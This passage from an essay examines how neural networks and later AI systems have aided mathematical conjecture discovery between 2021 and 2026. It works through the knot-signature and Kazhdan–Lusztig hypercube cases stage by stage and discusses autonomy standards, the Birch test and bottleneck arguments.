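# What machine-aided conjecture discovery in mathematics shows about automating scientific insight, 2021 to 2026

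## The stages of mathematical discovery and what would count as automating them

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that mathematicians believe to be true but have not proved. Many famous conjectures began when somebody computed examples and noticed a regularity, by hand in the eighteenth century and by computer since the early 1960s. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) dates the arrival of machine learning in pure mathematics to 2017, when he fed geometric data to a neural network, a program that learns to predict one thing from another by adjusting many numerical weights. The best-known early results are two conjectures that mathematicians found with the help of neural networks in 2021. People chose those problems, interpreted the patterns and wrote the statements. By 2025 and 2026, some systems could propose their own conjectures, and language models had begun to settle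 problems that had been open for decades.

Whether any of this automates insight depends on what discovery consists of and which part of it slows the rest. Mathematics is a good place to look because it requires little apparatus. An AI system in a laboratory has to wait for reagents to mix and cells to grow. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiments in mathematics are cheap, fast and digital, and that the data are clean. If something in mathematics is slow, the cause is probably the thinking.

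### One small example, from question to explanation

Discovery divides roughly into seven stages: choosing a question, computing examples, finding a pattern, stating a conjecture, testing it, proving it, and explaining why it holds. Burtsev and colleagues instead use four overlapping phases (setting the agenda, formalising ideas, proposing conjectures, solving and verifying), and say that their model is not definitive. It does not include explanation as a separate phase, though, and explanation is an important part of discovery.

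Suppose somebody asks what happens when one adds up odd numbers. Nothing in arithmetic forced this question, and they could just as well have asked about numbers ending in 7. The computation is easy: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. They would quickly notice the pattern that all three totals are squares. They might then conjecture that any run of consecutive odd numbers adds up to a square.

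The conjecture that consecutive odd numbers always add up to a square is false, because 3 + 5 = 8. A mathematician can then go back a stage or two and form a narrower, more precise conjecture, that the first n odd numbers add up to n². A computer can confirm this for a million values of n in moments, but that doesn't prove it for every n. A pattern can hold for many values and then fail, as n² + n + 41 does: it is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41 × 41.

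The usual proof is by induction. The claim holds for n = 1. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the claim holds for n + 1 too, and therefore for every n. A reader can check each step and still not see what squares have to do with odd numbers. A drawing shows the connection. If n² dots are arranged in a square, a border made of a row along one side, a column along the next side and a dot in the corner between them turns it into the next larger square. This border contains 2n + 1 dots, which is the next odd number. The drawing also shows why the failed conjecture was wrong. A run of odd numbers that starts at 3 builds the same square without its first dot, so 3 + 5 = 9 − 1, and a run that starts later leaves out a bigger square, so 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 − 4.

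Both arguments use the same algebra, and someone fluent may see the drawing in the formula. But whether a proof is correct and whether it explains are separate questions. A proof is correct if every step follows from what came before. It explains if it shows which feature of the objects makes the statement true, and then it usually helps with related cases too. A machine can check correctness. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, would accept the induction argument, but that wouldn't show whether anyone had learnt why the statement holds. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, place the true value of a proof in the insights and tools it offers the rest of mathematics, which are much harder to score. As a proxy, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes using citations to track how much people go on to use concepts that AI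 systems discover, but those citations would take years to accumulate.

Published papers leave out most of this process. Mathematicians doodle, make mistakes and try things until they reach something sensible, and only then write it up with the definitions first and the theorems after. *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (He, 2024) describes papers as "written backwards" for this reason. A language model trained on papers therefore gets far more examples of finished proofs than of the trial and error that preceded them.

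### Collaborator or autonomous discoverer

A machine is a collaborator when it does some of the stages and people must do the rest to get a result. It is an autonomous discoverer when it does all of them, including choosing the question, without mathematical input from people.

Several published scales reserve their top level for systems that choose their own research problems. On the 0-to-5 scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a level 4 system formulates subsidiary questions inside a broad domain that people have defined, and only a level 5 system identifies important problems by itself. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model for mathematics and search, separates high from full autonomy in AI research by whether the system also identifies the research objectives. Even at the highest level of the scale in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide,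 a person still supplies the idea or question, and at the end verifies correctness and decides what merits publication.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sets a much lower standard, under which a system is an autonomous research agent if it, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. A program that is given the statement about the first n odd numbers and finds the induction proof unaided would qualify, although it completed only one of the seven stages. A press release that uses the word "autonomous" may mean either standard, so it is safer to report autonomy stage by stage. In *ZGCM-1*, for example, the project's contributors rated experimentation and deployment as highly autonomous and the design of the model's architecture as much less so. A single grade for the whole project would have hidden that difference.

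### The Birch test

In the autumn of 2023 mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge watched a recorded lecture by Bryan Birch. In the early 1960s Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had used a Cambridge computer to plot data on elliptic curves, a family of equations central to number theory, and had arrived at a conjecture that is now a Millennium Prize Problem. Some of the programme's participants then proposed, half in jest, a standard for machine discovery under Birch's name, which He and Mikhail Burtsev reported in *Nature* at the start of 2024. A discovery has to meet three conditions, which He spelled out later that year:

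- Automatic: the AI system makes the discovery entirely by spotting patterns, with no human intervention.
- Interpretable: the statement is precise to a human mathematician, who could not tell it from one by a human colleague.
- Non-trivial: the statement is substantial enough that the community of human experts will work on it.

Interpretability is the easiest of these criteria to apply. Neural networks have learnt to predict certain topological invariants of geometric spaces with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy, but He still fails them because nobody could extract a formula from them. In terms of the small example, such a network has found the pattern but not produced a conjecture.

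The meaning of "automatic" varies widely. *Mathematics* (He, 2025) rules out human intervention in choosing the data, the literature and the algorithm. Read literally, that excludes nearly everything, since somebody always picks the training data. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) reads the condition loosely. Das asked a conjecture-generating system for an inequality between the count of primes and the count of twin primes, "something simple yet non-trivial", and considers the condition met because the prompt named a topic but no precise objective. Under the strict reading, this example fails because a person both chose the topic and supplied the library files that the system used.

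He judges that the 2021 knot-theory result fails the non-triviality condition because the mathematicians who found it also proved it. A quick proof therefore counts against a discovery, and the condition measures how hard a statement is to prove as well as how much it matters. The condition also can't be applied on the day of a discovery, because it depends on what other mathematicians do next.

As of November 2026, He holds that no major conjecture raised by AI has passed the test. The same essay describes several machine solutions from the summer of 2026, all to problems that people had posed, as automatic, interpretable and hardly trivial. These judgments are consistent only if the test is about raising questions rather than answering them. That seems to be the intention, since creating new problems, conjectures and fields is, on this account, close to the core of the test.

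### Three claims about the slow step

A bottleneck is the stage that limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the other stages become. Work tends to pile up in front of it. Three stages of mathematical discovery are candidates, and people who argue for one often cite facts that would support another.

One claim is that finding patterns is the slow step in mathematical discovery. Ju and Dong describe the traditional way of forming a conjecture as a long cycle of guessing at a relationship, attempting a proof and refining the guess. A person can take in only a few variables at a time, and He calls pattern recognition in high-dimensional data the one thing that AI can undeniably do better than people. If patterns are the bottleneck, people should be able to state and prove a result fairly soon after a machine finds the pattern, and fields with large tables of examples should advance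 faster than comparable fields without them. Machine-found patterns that remain unproved for years would count against the claim, as would accurate predictions that never become mathematical statements. The networks with 99.9 per cent accuracy are already weak evidence against it.

Others hold that proving and explaining are slow, and some famous conjectures support them. In the 1790s the teenage Gauss looked at tables of primes and saw that the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved it in 1896, after other mathematicians had built the complex analysis that the proof required. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer's conjecture is still open after some sixty years. But people are more likely to remember cases like these than conjectures that were proved in two weeks. A machine that makes proof fast would provide better evidence. If mathematicians could then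 do markedly more with the results, that would support the claim. If proofs became plentiful and mathematics advanced no faster, that would weaken at least the part about proving. Explanation would still be the bottleneck if the proofs were correct but nobody could use or adapt them.

The remaining claim is that choosing worthwhile questions is the hard part. Burtsev and colleagues call it one of the most distinctly human acts in research and say that AI systems lack the taste for it. They report that most of the conjectures such systems generate are trivial, already known or false, and that human experts still sort them. Burtsev adds that the notable machine results of summer 2026 all began with mathematicians who cared about the question. This shows that mathematicians chose the questions, but not whether choosing them took long. A public list contains some 700 problems that Paul Erdős,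 who had excellent taste, chose decades ago, so worthwhile questions do not seem scarce. The claim would be stronger if machines solved most well-posed problems and mathematicians found the answers mostly uninteresting. It would be weaker if questions chosen by a machine attracted as much later work as those chosen by people.

### What a faster stage is worth

Suppose a stage takes up a share p of the total working time, and a machine makes that stage s times faster. If the whole process used to take one unit of time, the untouched stages still take 1 − p and the accelerated stage takes p/s. The process as a whole therefore becomes faster by a factor of

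1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. As an invented example, suppose finding patterns takes a fifth of the time, so p = 0.2. A machine that does it ten times faster makes discovery 1.22 times as fast. A machine that does it instantly, with s unlimited, makes discovery 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast, which is the most that better pattern-finding can achieve. If proving and explaining took 70 per cent of the time (also invented), doing them ten times faster would make discovery 2.7 times as fast, and doing them instantly would make it 3.3 times as fast.

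As the example of 3 + 5 = 8 showed, discovery doesn't fit the formula's assumptions that each stage runs once, in order, and that speeding one up leaves the others unchanged. The quality of a stage's output can matter more than its speed. Suppose, in another invented example, that each attempt at a discovery takes 20 days of pattern-finding and 80 days of other work, and that half of all conjectures turn out false after the full 100 days, which sends the work back to the start. A success then takes two attempts on average, or 200 days. Now suppose a machine finds patterns instantly. If its conjectures are true as often as before, a success takes 160 days, a gain of 1.25 times. If only one in four is true, a success takes four attempts of 80 days, or 320 days, which is slower than working without the machine. If four in five are true, a success takes 100 days, a twofold gain that exceeds the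 formula's limit of 1.25.

Feedback can also help, because time spent on explanation can shorten the search for a new question. The drawing of dots explained one result and immediately suggested the next, about differences of squares. A formula with fixed shares can't account for this.

### Successes and attempts

Claims about automation are mostly counts of successes, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems attempted. One list includes 13 Erdős problems resolved out of some 700, which is under 2 per cent. It also credits OpenAI with resolving ten open problems, announced on 1 August 2026, but doesn't give the number attempted, so the success rate could be high or very low.

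The best-documented case in the same essay is a set of 49 open problems that the research organisation Epoch AI collected, with grades of importance fixed in advance. By autumn 2026, AI systems had solved five alone and people working with AI had solved another five, so only the first five count as autonomous solutions. Difficulty also matters. Six of the ten solved problems came from the 22 with the lowest grade, and four came from the 27 with higher grades.

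Repeated runs raise a similar problem. Ding and colleagues warn that a published result may have been selected afterwards from many attempts, and they want the selection disclosed. Disclosure matters more for conjectures that rest on numerical tests than for formal proofs. A formal proof is correct however many failed attempts preceded it, so leaving out the failures affects only estimates of cost and reliability. But if a program generates 1,000 false conjectures and each has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the tests (invented figures again), about ten will survive, and each will look well supported if shown alone. In a real case that Das recounts, language models produced 792 conjectures about soluble groups, a class of objects in abstract algebra. About 420 were distinct, and no counterexample was found to 40 of those.

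## 2021: two conjectures found with the help of neural networks

The two conjectures of 2021 can be examined stage by stage because the people who found them published their data, their networks and a first guess that turned out to be false. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) described both cases in *Nature* that December. Most of the fourteen authors worked at DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent company. The authors also included András Juhász and Marc Lackenby of Oxford, who study knots, and Geordie Williamson of Sydney, who works in representation theory, the study of symmetry using matrices. Williamson had met DeepMind's chief executive in 2018. *Mathematical discoveries take intuition and creativity*, his article for the public in The Conversation, explains what he hoped for. Computers had long done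 lengthy calculations for mathematicians like him, but they usually couldn't suggest a line of attack.

### The procedure

The method needs a family of objects with two properties, one of which might determine the other. The *Nature* paper illustrates it with convex polyhedra, such as cubes and pyramids. Euler's formula gives the number of faces as the number of edges minus the number of vertices plus 2, so a cube has 12 − 8 + 2 = 6. If nobody knew the formula, a mathematician could look for it like this:

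1. The mathematician suspects that some measurements of a polyhedron (its vertices, edges, volume and surface area, say) determine how many faces it has.
2. Software generates a large collection of polyhedra and computes the measurements and the number of faces for each.
3. A neural network trains on most of the collection, learning to predict the number of faces from the measurements.
4. The mathematician compares the network's accuracy on the remaining polyhedra with the accuracy of guessing. If the network does clearly better, there is probably a relation to find.
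5. An attribution technique estimates which inputs the predictions depend on. Here it should pick out the vertices and edges and give little weight to volume and area.
6. The mathematician works out a formula that uses those inputs and states it as a conjecture.
7. People and computers look for counterexamples, especially among unusual polyhedra. If they find one, the mathematician goes back and narrows the conjecture or changes the sample.
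8. Somebody proves the conjecture that survives.

In both cases the attribution technique was gradient saliency, which uses derivatives to estimate how much a network's output would change if one input changed slightly. It is easy to compute, but Williamson notes in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) that it is apparently very brittle in real-world applications. The team retrained its networks ten times to check that the same features stood out each time.

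A network that does no better than guessing at step 4 proves little, because some simple rules are hard for networks to learn. The survey gives the example of deciding whether a string of ten 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. There are only 1,024 such strings, but an ordinary network trained on a tenth of them does not reliably get the others right. Changing any single digit flips the answer, and networks do poorly on functions this sensitive.

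The form of the input also affects what a network can learn. Given permutations of 35 numbers as lists, a network learnt within seconds to mark the places where a number is followed by a smaller one. The same network got almost no answers right when it had to mark each number i that comes after i + 1, although this is the same task applied to the inverse permutation. When the researchers supplied the permutations as matrices, the difference disappeared. Somebody therefore has to choose a suitable way to write the objects down before a network can find a pattern, and that choice often takes mathematical knowledge.

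### Knots: the signature and the natural slope

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots are equivalent if one can be moved into the shape of the other without cutting it. An invariant is a quantity that is the same for any two equivalent knots. Algebra and geometry provide quite different invariants, and mathematicians knew of few connections between the two kinds. Juhász, Lackenby and their collaborators at DeepMind suspected that the geometric invariants would predict some of the algebraic ones.

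They chose the signature, σ, as the algebraic invariant. To compute it, one takes a surface whose only edge is the knot, like a soap film on a loop of wire, and fills a symmetric matrix with numbers that count how loops on the surface link with one another. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. For a knot it is always an even integer, and it is easy to calculate for large knots too.

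The geometric invariants describe the space left when the knot is removed. For most knots, called hyperbolic knots, this space has exactly one hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Because this geometry is unique, its volume and lengths are invariants of the knot. A tube with a flat surface surrounds the missing knot, and cutting the surface open gives a parallelogram. One side, the meridian, goes once around the tube, and the other, the longitude, goes once along the knot. If the parallelogram is turned so that the longitude points along the positive real axis of the complex plane, the longitude is a positive number λ and the meridian is a complex number μ.

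The main data were about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings, from a census, and about a million random knot diagrams with 80 crossings. Ordinary mathematical software computed the invariants. The computer scientist Ernest Davis counts about twelve geometric invariants as inputs in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), his critical review of the *Nature* paper. The network was small, with three hidden layers of 300 units, and chose among the possible values of the signature. It was right for 78 per cent of the knots held back from training, against a baseline of 25 per cent. It was never wrong by more than 2, the smallest possible error because the signature is always even.

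To see which inputs mattered, the team took the derivative of the network's error with respect to each input and averaged its size over all the knots. The average was largest for three inputs: λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A second network given only these three inputs did as well as the first.

The network could now predict the signature from three numbers, but nobody had a formula. The mathematicians supplied one by thinking about the parallelogram. Suppose that somebody sets off from the meridian at a right angle and walks straight ahead across the flat surface. They eventually return to the meridian, having travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians. This number, which need not be whole, is the natural slope:

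slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ·Re(μ)/|μ|²

where K is the knot and Re means the real part. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, the natural slope is zero, and it grows in size as the parallelogram leans. The companion paper on knots, Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, gives two examples. The stevedore knot, which has six crossings, has λ ≈ 3.93 and μ ≈ 0.72 + 1.02i, so its natural slope is about 1.83. Its signature is 0. A twelve-crossing knot labelled 12a52 has λ ≈ 27.72 and μ ≈ −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a natural slope of about −18.6, and its signature is −8. The natural slope is roughly twice the signature. A linear model that used the slope alone also reached 78 per cent accuracy, so this one number captured everything that the network had extracted from the geometry.

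The first conjecture was that the gap between the two quantities is at most proportional to the volume of the surrounding space, plus a constant. In symbols, there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁·vol(K) + c₂.

This conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it. The team found counterexamples among about 36,000 additional knots, which they generated by choosing braids of four, five or six strands to try to disprove the conjecture and joining their ends.

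The companion paper shows why no choice of constants can work. If three strands of a knot run in the same direction through a ring and are given q full twists, the natural slope changes by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q, so the gap between them grows roughly in proportion to q. The volume stays below a fixed bound however many twists there are, so the gap eventually exceeds any bound that depends only on volume.

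Random sampling would probably never have exposed the problem. The companion paper conjectures that, for almost all large knots, the gap is at most a constant times the square root of the volume, plus another constant. This bound is tighter than the one that failed. The earliest plots also suggested that the signature and the real part of μ have the same sign whenever the signature is large relative to the square root of the volume. Heavily twisted knots turned out to be counterexamples to that guess too. A network's accuracy is evidence only about the kind of knots in its sample, and finding the exceptions required people who could recognize unusual knots.

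The corrected statement uses the injectivity radius, inj(K), which measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. It is the largest radius such that a ball of that size, centred anywhere outside the tube, doesn't run into itself. This quantity was among the next most important inputs in the attribution results. The theorem is that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)/inj(K)³.

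Heavily twisted knots satisfy the inequality because their injectivity radius shrinks, which makes the right-hand side larger. For most knots the radius isn't very small, so the bound is useful in practice. The computed examples show that c must be at least 0.23392, and the team thinks it reasonable to conjecture that 0.3 is enough. A second theorem avoids the injectivity radius by adding a correction for certain very short loops in the space.

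The proof uses no machine learning. The mathematicians first divide the space around the knot into tetrahedra, and show that they need at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³ of them. From pieces of these tetrahedra they build a surface that has the knot as its edge and wraps around it in a particular way, described by n, the even whole number closest to the natural slope. A formula that Gordon and Litherland published in 1978 then gives the signature as

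2σ(K) = n + 2σ(G)

where G is a matrix that belongs to the surface. A surface made of few pieces has a small matrix, and the signature of a matrix can't exceed its size. Twice the signature is therefore close to n, which is itself within 1 of the natural slope. The argument explains the pattern as well as proving it, since it shows that the slope determines how the surface must wrap around the knot, and that the wrapping contributes most of the signature.

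Topologists make new three-dimensional spaces by removing a tube around a knot and gluing it back along a different curve, which they label with a number. Most choices give another hyperbolic space, and the theorem also helps to locate the exceptions, whose numbers should lie near −2σ(K). For one well-known pretzel knot, the signature is −8, so −2σ(K) is 16, and the companion paper lists exceptions from 16 to 20. Apparently no one had noticed this close connection with the signature before.

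### Permutations: the hypercube formula

The representation theory project began with the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture, which George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer had independently proposed in the 1980s. Mathematicians had proved it only in special cases. It concerns permutations, or rearrangements of a list of numbers. Sₙ is the set of all permutations of n numbers, so S₄ contains the 24 rearrangements of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

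An inversion is a pair of numbers in the wrong order. The permutation 0213 has one inversion, because 2 comes before 1, and 2301 has four. To draw the Bruhat graph, one joins two permutations with an edge whenever swapping two numbers turns one into the other, and places the permutation with more inversions higher up. A Bruhat interval from x to y consists of everything on the downward paths from y to x. The interval from 0213 to 2301 contains ten permutations on four levels:

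- 2301 at the top
- 0321, 1302, 2031 and 2103 below it
- 0231, 0312, 1203 and 2013 below those
- 0213 at the bottom.

Each pair x and y also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, P(q), which has whole-number coefficients and can be defined geometrically. The permutation y determines a space called a Schubert variety, and x determines a point in it. The coefficient of qⁱ is the dimension of the local intersection cohomology group in degree 2i, which describes the shape of the space near that point. In practice, computers calculate the polynomials by working outwards from the permutation that leaves everything in order, and each calculation may need any of the earlier ones.

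The polynomial is 1 exactly when every permutation in the interval has the same number of edges. In the interval from 0213 to 2301, the top and bottom permutations have four edges each and the other eight have three, and the polynomial is 1 + q. The *Nature* paper names S₅ as the first group with a polynomial other than 1, but this example is in S₄.

The interval from 1032 to 3120 contains different permutations, but its graph has the same shape, and its polynomial is also 1 + q. If the conjecture is true, intervals with the same graph always have the same polynomial, so the graph without its labels is in principle enough to work out the polynomial. Williamson's survey compares the problem to recognising a cat in a photograph, since both go from a complicated input to a simple answer. The graphs quickly become too large to study by eye. The largest interval in S₉ has 362,880 permutations.

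S₉ has billions of intervals, most of them with unhelpfully simple polynomials. The team removed redundant cases and kept one interval for each combination of polynomial and graph size, which left 24,322 graphs, and trained on 80 per cent of them. The team used a graph network, which stores a list of numbers at each node and updates it from the lists at neighbouring nodes, in this case four times. Each list began with only the numbers of edges arriving at and leaving the node. The designers modelled the network on known algorithms that compute the polynomials from named permutations, so it already contained some human knowledge of the problem.

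The network predicted each coefficient separately, and Davis reports accuracies between 63 and 98 per cent. The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the intervals. When they used a part of the graph that earlier work by Tom Braden and Robert MacPherson had suggested, the accuracies rose to between 95.6 and 99 per cent. This suggested that this part of the graph contained enough information to determine the polynomial.

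For attribution, the team took the nodes to which the predictions were most sensitive, roughly the top 1 per cent, and looked at the edges between them. Every edge in a Bruhat graph is a swap of two numbers. The researchers knew which permutation each node stood for, although the network was not given this information, so they could count which swaps occurred most often in the important parts of the graphs. Swaps involving the smallest or the largest number were more common there than in the graphs as a whole, and swaps of consecutive numbers were rarer. The result held over ten retrainings, most clearly when the network was predicting the coefficients of q³ and q⁴. One might expect swaps of consecutive numbers to behave differently because of how the polynomials are defined, but nobody had expected the smallest and largest numbers to matter so much.

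Williamson and his colleagues then asked what happens when the swaps that move 0 are separated from the others. In the small example, four of the ten permutations start with 0: 0213 (the bottom one), 0231, 0312 and 0321. Without the 0, they form an interval of permutations of 1, 2 and 3, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Two swaps that move 0 lead from 0213 to permutations outside this set, 1203 and 2013. Both of those lead up to 2103, so 0213, 1203, 2013 and 2103 form a square.

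In larger intervals these outgoing edges form cubes and their higher-dimensional equivalents, called hypercubes. The companion paper, Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2021), in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, turns this into a definition that doesn't mention the names of the permutations. A hypercube decomposition is a choice of a part J of the interval such that:

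- J consists of some node z, other than the top one, and everything below z.
- Whenever J contains two adjoining edges of a diamond (a four-node figure with one node at the top, two in the middle and one at the bottom), it contains the whole diamond.
- At each node of J, any set of edges arriving from outside J spans exactly one hypercube, provided that none of the nodes they come from lies above another.

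The new formula calculates a slightly altered version of the polynomial, from which the original is easy to recover. If y has d more inversions than x, the altered version is

∂P(q) = (P(q) − qᵈ·P(1/q))/(1 − q).

In the formula, ∂P is the sum of an inductive piece, which comes from J, and a hypercube piece, which comes from the rest. Both pieces use only the already known polynomials for smaller intervals.

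In the small example, d = 3 and J is the set of four permutations that begin with 0. The inductive piece is ∂P for the smaller interval from 0213 to 0321, where the polynomial is 1 and the difference in inversions is 2, so it equals (1 − q²)/(1 − q) = 1 + q. For the hypercube piece, each of the two edges that leave the bottom contributes 1 and the square they span contributes q − 1, for a total of 1 + q. Replacing q by 1/q and multiplying by q² then gives the hypercube piece, q + q². The two pieces add up to 1 + 2q + q². The definition of ∂P gives the same result for P = 1 + q, since (1 + q − q² − q³)/(1 − q) = 1 + 2q + q².

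Blundell and colleagues proved that the formula works for the decomposition that keeps 0 in place. Their geometric proof divides a space into two parts that correspond to the two pieces of the formula. But a person who has only the graph doesn't know where 0 is, so this theorem doesn't settle the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture. The new conjecture is that every hypercube decomposition gives the right answer. If that is true, the person can calculate the polynomial from any hypercube decomposition they find in the graph, which would prove combinatorial invariance for permutations. It would not prove it for all the related groups, because the symmetry group of the icosahedron contains an interval that has no hypercube decomposition.

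Computers checked the new conjecture on all roughly three million intervals up to S₇ and on a sample from S₈ and S₉. The *Nature* paper puts the sample at more than 130,000 different graphs, and the companion paper puts it at over a million. The published accounts don't explain the difference, but the conjecture was well tested by either count when it appeared. Mathematicians have since proved special cases, beginning with *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023). The problem was still open in May 2026, when *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) appeared. An OpenAI model's claimed proof followed five months later.

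### Who did what

Both projects were human-in-the-loop discoveries. The networks could be trained within several hours on a computer with one graphics processor, but that doesn't include the work of choosing the data and the form of the input. Getting from attribution to the permutation conjecture also took "considerable work", according to Williamson's survey. The two cases point to different bottlenecks. Once the mathematicians knew the knot pattern, they corrected and proved the statement within the same project, as one would expect if finding the pattern had been the slow step. In the permutation case, the mathematicians had a precise, well-tested conjecture but couldn't prove it.

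| Stage | Knots | Permutations |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People, who took up a conjecture from the 1980s |
| Computing examples | Conventional software, on knots that people selected | Conventional software, on intervals that people selected |
| Detecting a relation | Machine: neural network | Machine: graph network, after people improved the input |
| Finding which features matter | Machine: attribution | Machine and people: attribution found the important nodes, and people identified the swaps |
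| Stating the conjecture | People, who defined the natural slope | People, who defined hypercube decompositions |
| Testing it | People designed the difficult braids, and software computed their invariants | Software checked millions of intervals |
| Proving it | People, after correcting the statement | People proved one case and left the general conjecture open |
| Explaining it | People, through the surface argument | People, through geometry, for the proved case only |

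The *Nature* paper claims that machine learning can guide a mathematician's intuition by confirming that a suspected relation exists and by helping the mathematician understand it. DeepMind's announcement, *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* (2021), goes further, describing discoveries that mathematicians "may otherwise never have found". Davis thinks "guiding intuition" is the wrong description. He argues that no teacher guides a student's intuition by reporting that a pattern holds in some percentage of cases and depends mostly on three features. In his view, the networks mainly marked many possible conjectures as false and a few as worth studying, and computer experiments have done much the same for decades. He also thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough for the knot problem, where only three of about twelve inputs mattered and there were millions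 of examples. The companion paper partly supports him. It credits machine learning with the first observation, but it also describes initial scatter plots in which the signature and the real part of μ already showed the strongest and most surprising correlation. For the permutations, Davis asks how many forms of input the team tried before finding one that worked.

The best reply to Davis comes from the permutation project, where he accepts that the network had a much larger role and provided information the mathematicians hadn't anticipated. Attribution picked out swaps involving the smallest and largest numbers, which hadn't been given to the network as candidates to accept or reject, and these swaps led Williamson's team to the decomposition. In a 2026 talk reported in *Enter the centaur* (Thomas, 2026), Williamson recalled that the network had directed his attention to a small part of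 a complicated graph. Part of a mathematician's intuition is a sense of where to look, so "guiding intuition" seems a fair description of that help. For the knots, Davis is probably right that simpler statistics could have found the relation, although the straight-line fit that makes it look easy uses the natural slope, which the mathematicians defined only after attribution had reduced the inputs to three.

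## 2021 to September 2026: how long explanation and proof took people

If proving and explaining are the slow stages of discovery, it should usually take a long time to prove a pattern found with a machine's help. The Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture fits this prediction. From the end of 2021 to September 2026, mathematicians proved special cases by several methods, but not the conjecture itself. The knot theorem does not fit, because there was no wait for its proof.

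### The gap that the 2021 formula left

The length of an interval is the number of levels climbed from its bottom to its top, so the interval from 0213 to 2301 has length 3. Before 2021, people had confirmed the conjecture for intervals of permutations up to length 8, and for every interval whose bottom is the permutation that leaves everything in order. The conjecture also covers the other Coxeter groups, which are generated by reflections. For Coxeter groups in general, it had been confirmed only up to length 4.

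The 2021 formula could cover all intervals of permutations at once. It is correct for the decomposition that keeps 0 in place, so the remaining step was to show that all hypercube decompositions of an interval give the same answer. Blundell and colleagues outlined a geometric argument for this, which would work if a certain cohomology group had a property called purity, or if a certain map between cohomology groups were surjective. Grant Barkley and Christian Gaetz noted in *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* that Blundell and colleagues could not complete the argument.

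### Advances that used hypercube decompositions

Most of the later work replaces the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial with a related one, written R̃, which counts paths. One can calculate the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials from the R̃ polynomials of an interval and all the smaller intervals inside it, and vice versa. To find R̃, one puts all the possible swaps in a suitable order, then takes the upward paths from the bottom of the interval to the top whose swaps come in increasing order. Each such path with h steps adds qʰ to the polynomial.

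In the interval from 012 to 210, with the swaps ordered 01, 02, 12, four paths have three steps, but only one of them, 012 → 102 → 120 → 210, is increasing. The fifth path swaps 0 and 2 in a single step and is also increasing, so R̃ = q³ + q. The unlabelled graph shows all five paths but not which ones are increasing. The Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture is equivalent to the claim that the graph nevertheless determines how many increasing paths of each length there are.

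Barkley and Gaetz posted the first new case in March 2023, about sixteen months after the 2021 formula. They use a hypercube decomposition to calculate a polynomial from the graph, and conjecture that each of its coefficients is at least as large as the matching coefficient of R̃. For the standard decomposition, the two polynomials are equal. If the conjecture is right, a person can find R̃ by trying every decomposition and taking the smallest result, without knowing which one is standard. The conjecture holds for all intervals in S₆, the smallest symmetric group in which a decomposition gives a result that is too large.

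They proved it for intervals that they call elementary. An interval is elementary if its graph has the same shape as the graph of some simple interval. To test whether an interval is simple, draw a dot for each number, and join two dots if swapping those numbers leads from the bottom of the interval to the next level up, still inside the interval. The interval is simple if the lines form no closed loop. For the interval from 0213 to 2301, the lines join 0 to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 0, which makes a loop, so the interval isn't simple.

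When the bottom permutation leaves everything in order, the lines join only neighbouring numbers and can't form a loop, so the theorem includes the main case already known. It was also the first proof of any new case by hypercube decompositions. Barkley and Gaetz thought a proof for arbitrary intervals could be within reach, since every interval of permutations has a hypercube decomposition, but three years later nobody had found such a proof.

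Francesco Brenti and Mario Marietti used the decompositions to find a different formula for R̃, which Margherita Zannoni explains in *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions*. Here a decomposition marks off an upper part of the interval. A shortcut is a permutation p in the marked part such that no shortest path from the bottom to p touches the marked part before reaching p. For a standard decomposition, R̃ is a sum with one term for each shortcut p. That term is qᵈ times the R̃ of the interval from p to the top, where d is the number of steps in a shortest path from the bottom to p.

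In the interval from 012 to 210, one standard decomposition marks the permutations that begin with 2, which are 201 and 210. Both are shortcuts. Permutation 201 is two steps from the bottom and one below the top, so it contributes q² · q. Permutation 210 is one step from the bottom and is the top, so it contributes q · 1. The total is q³ + q, as before.

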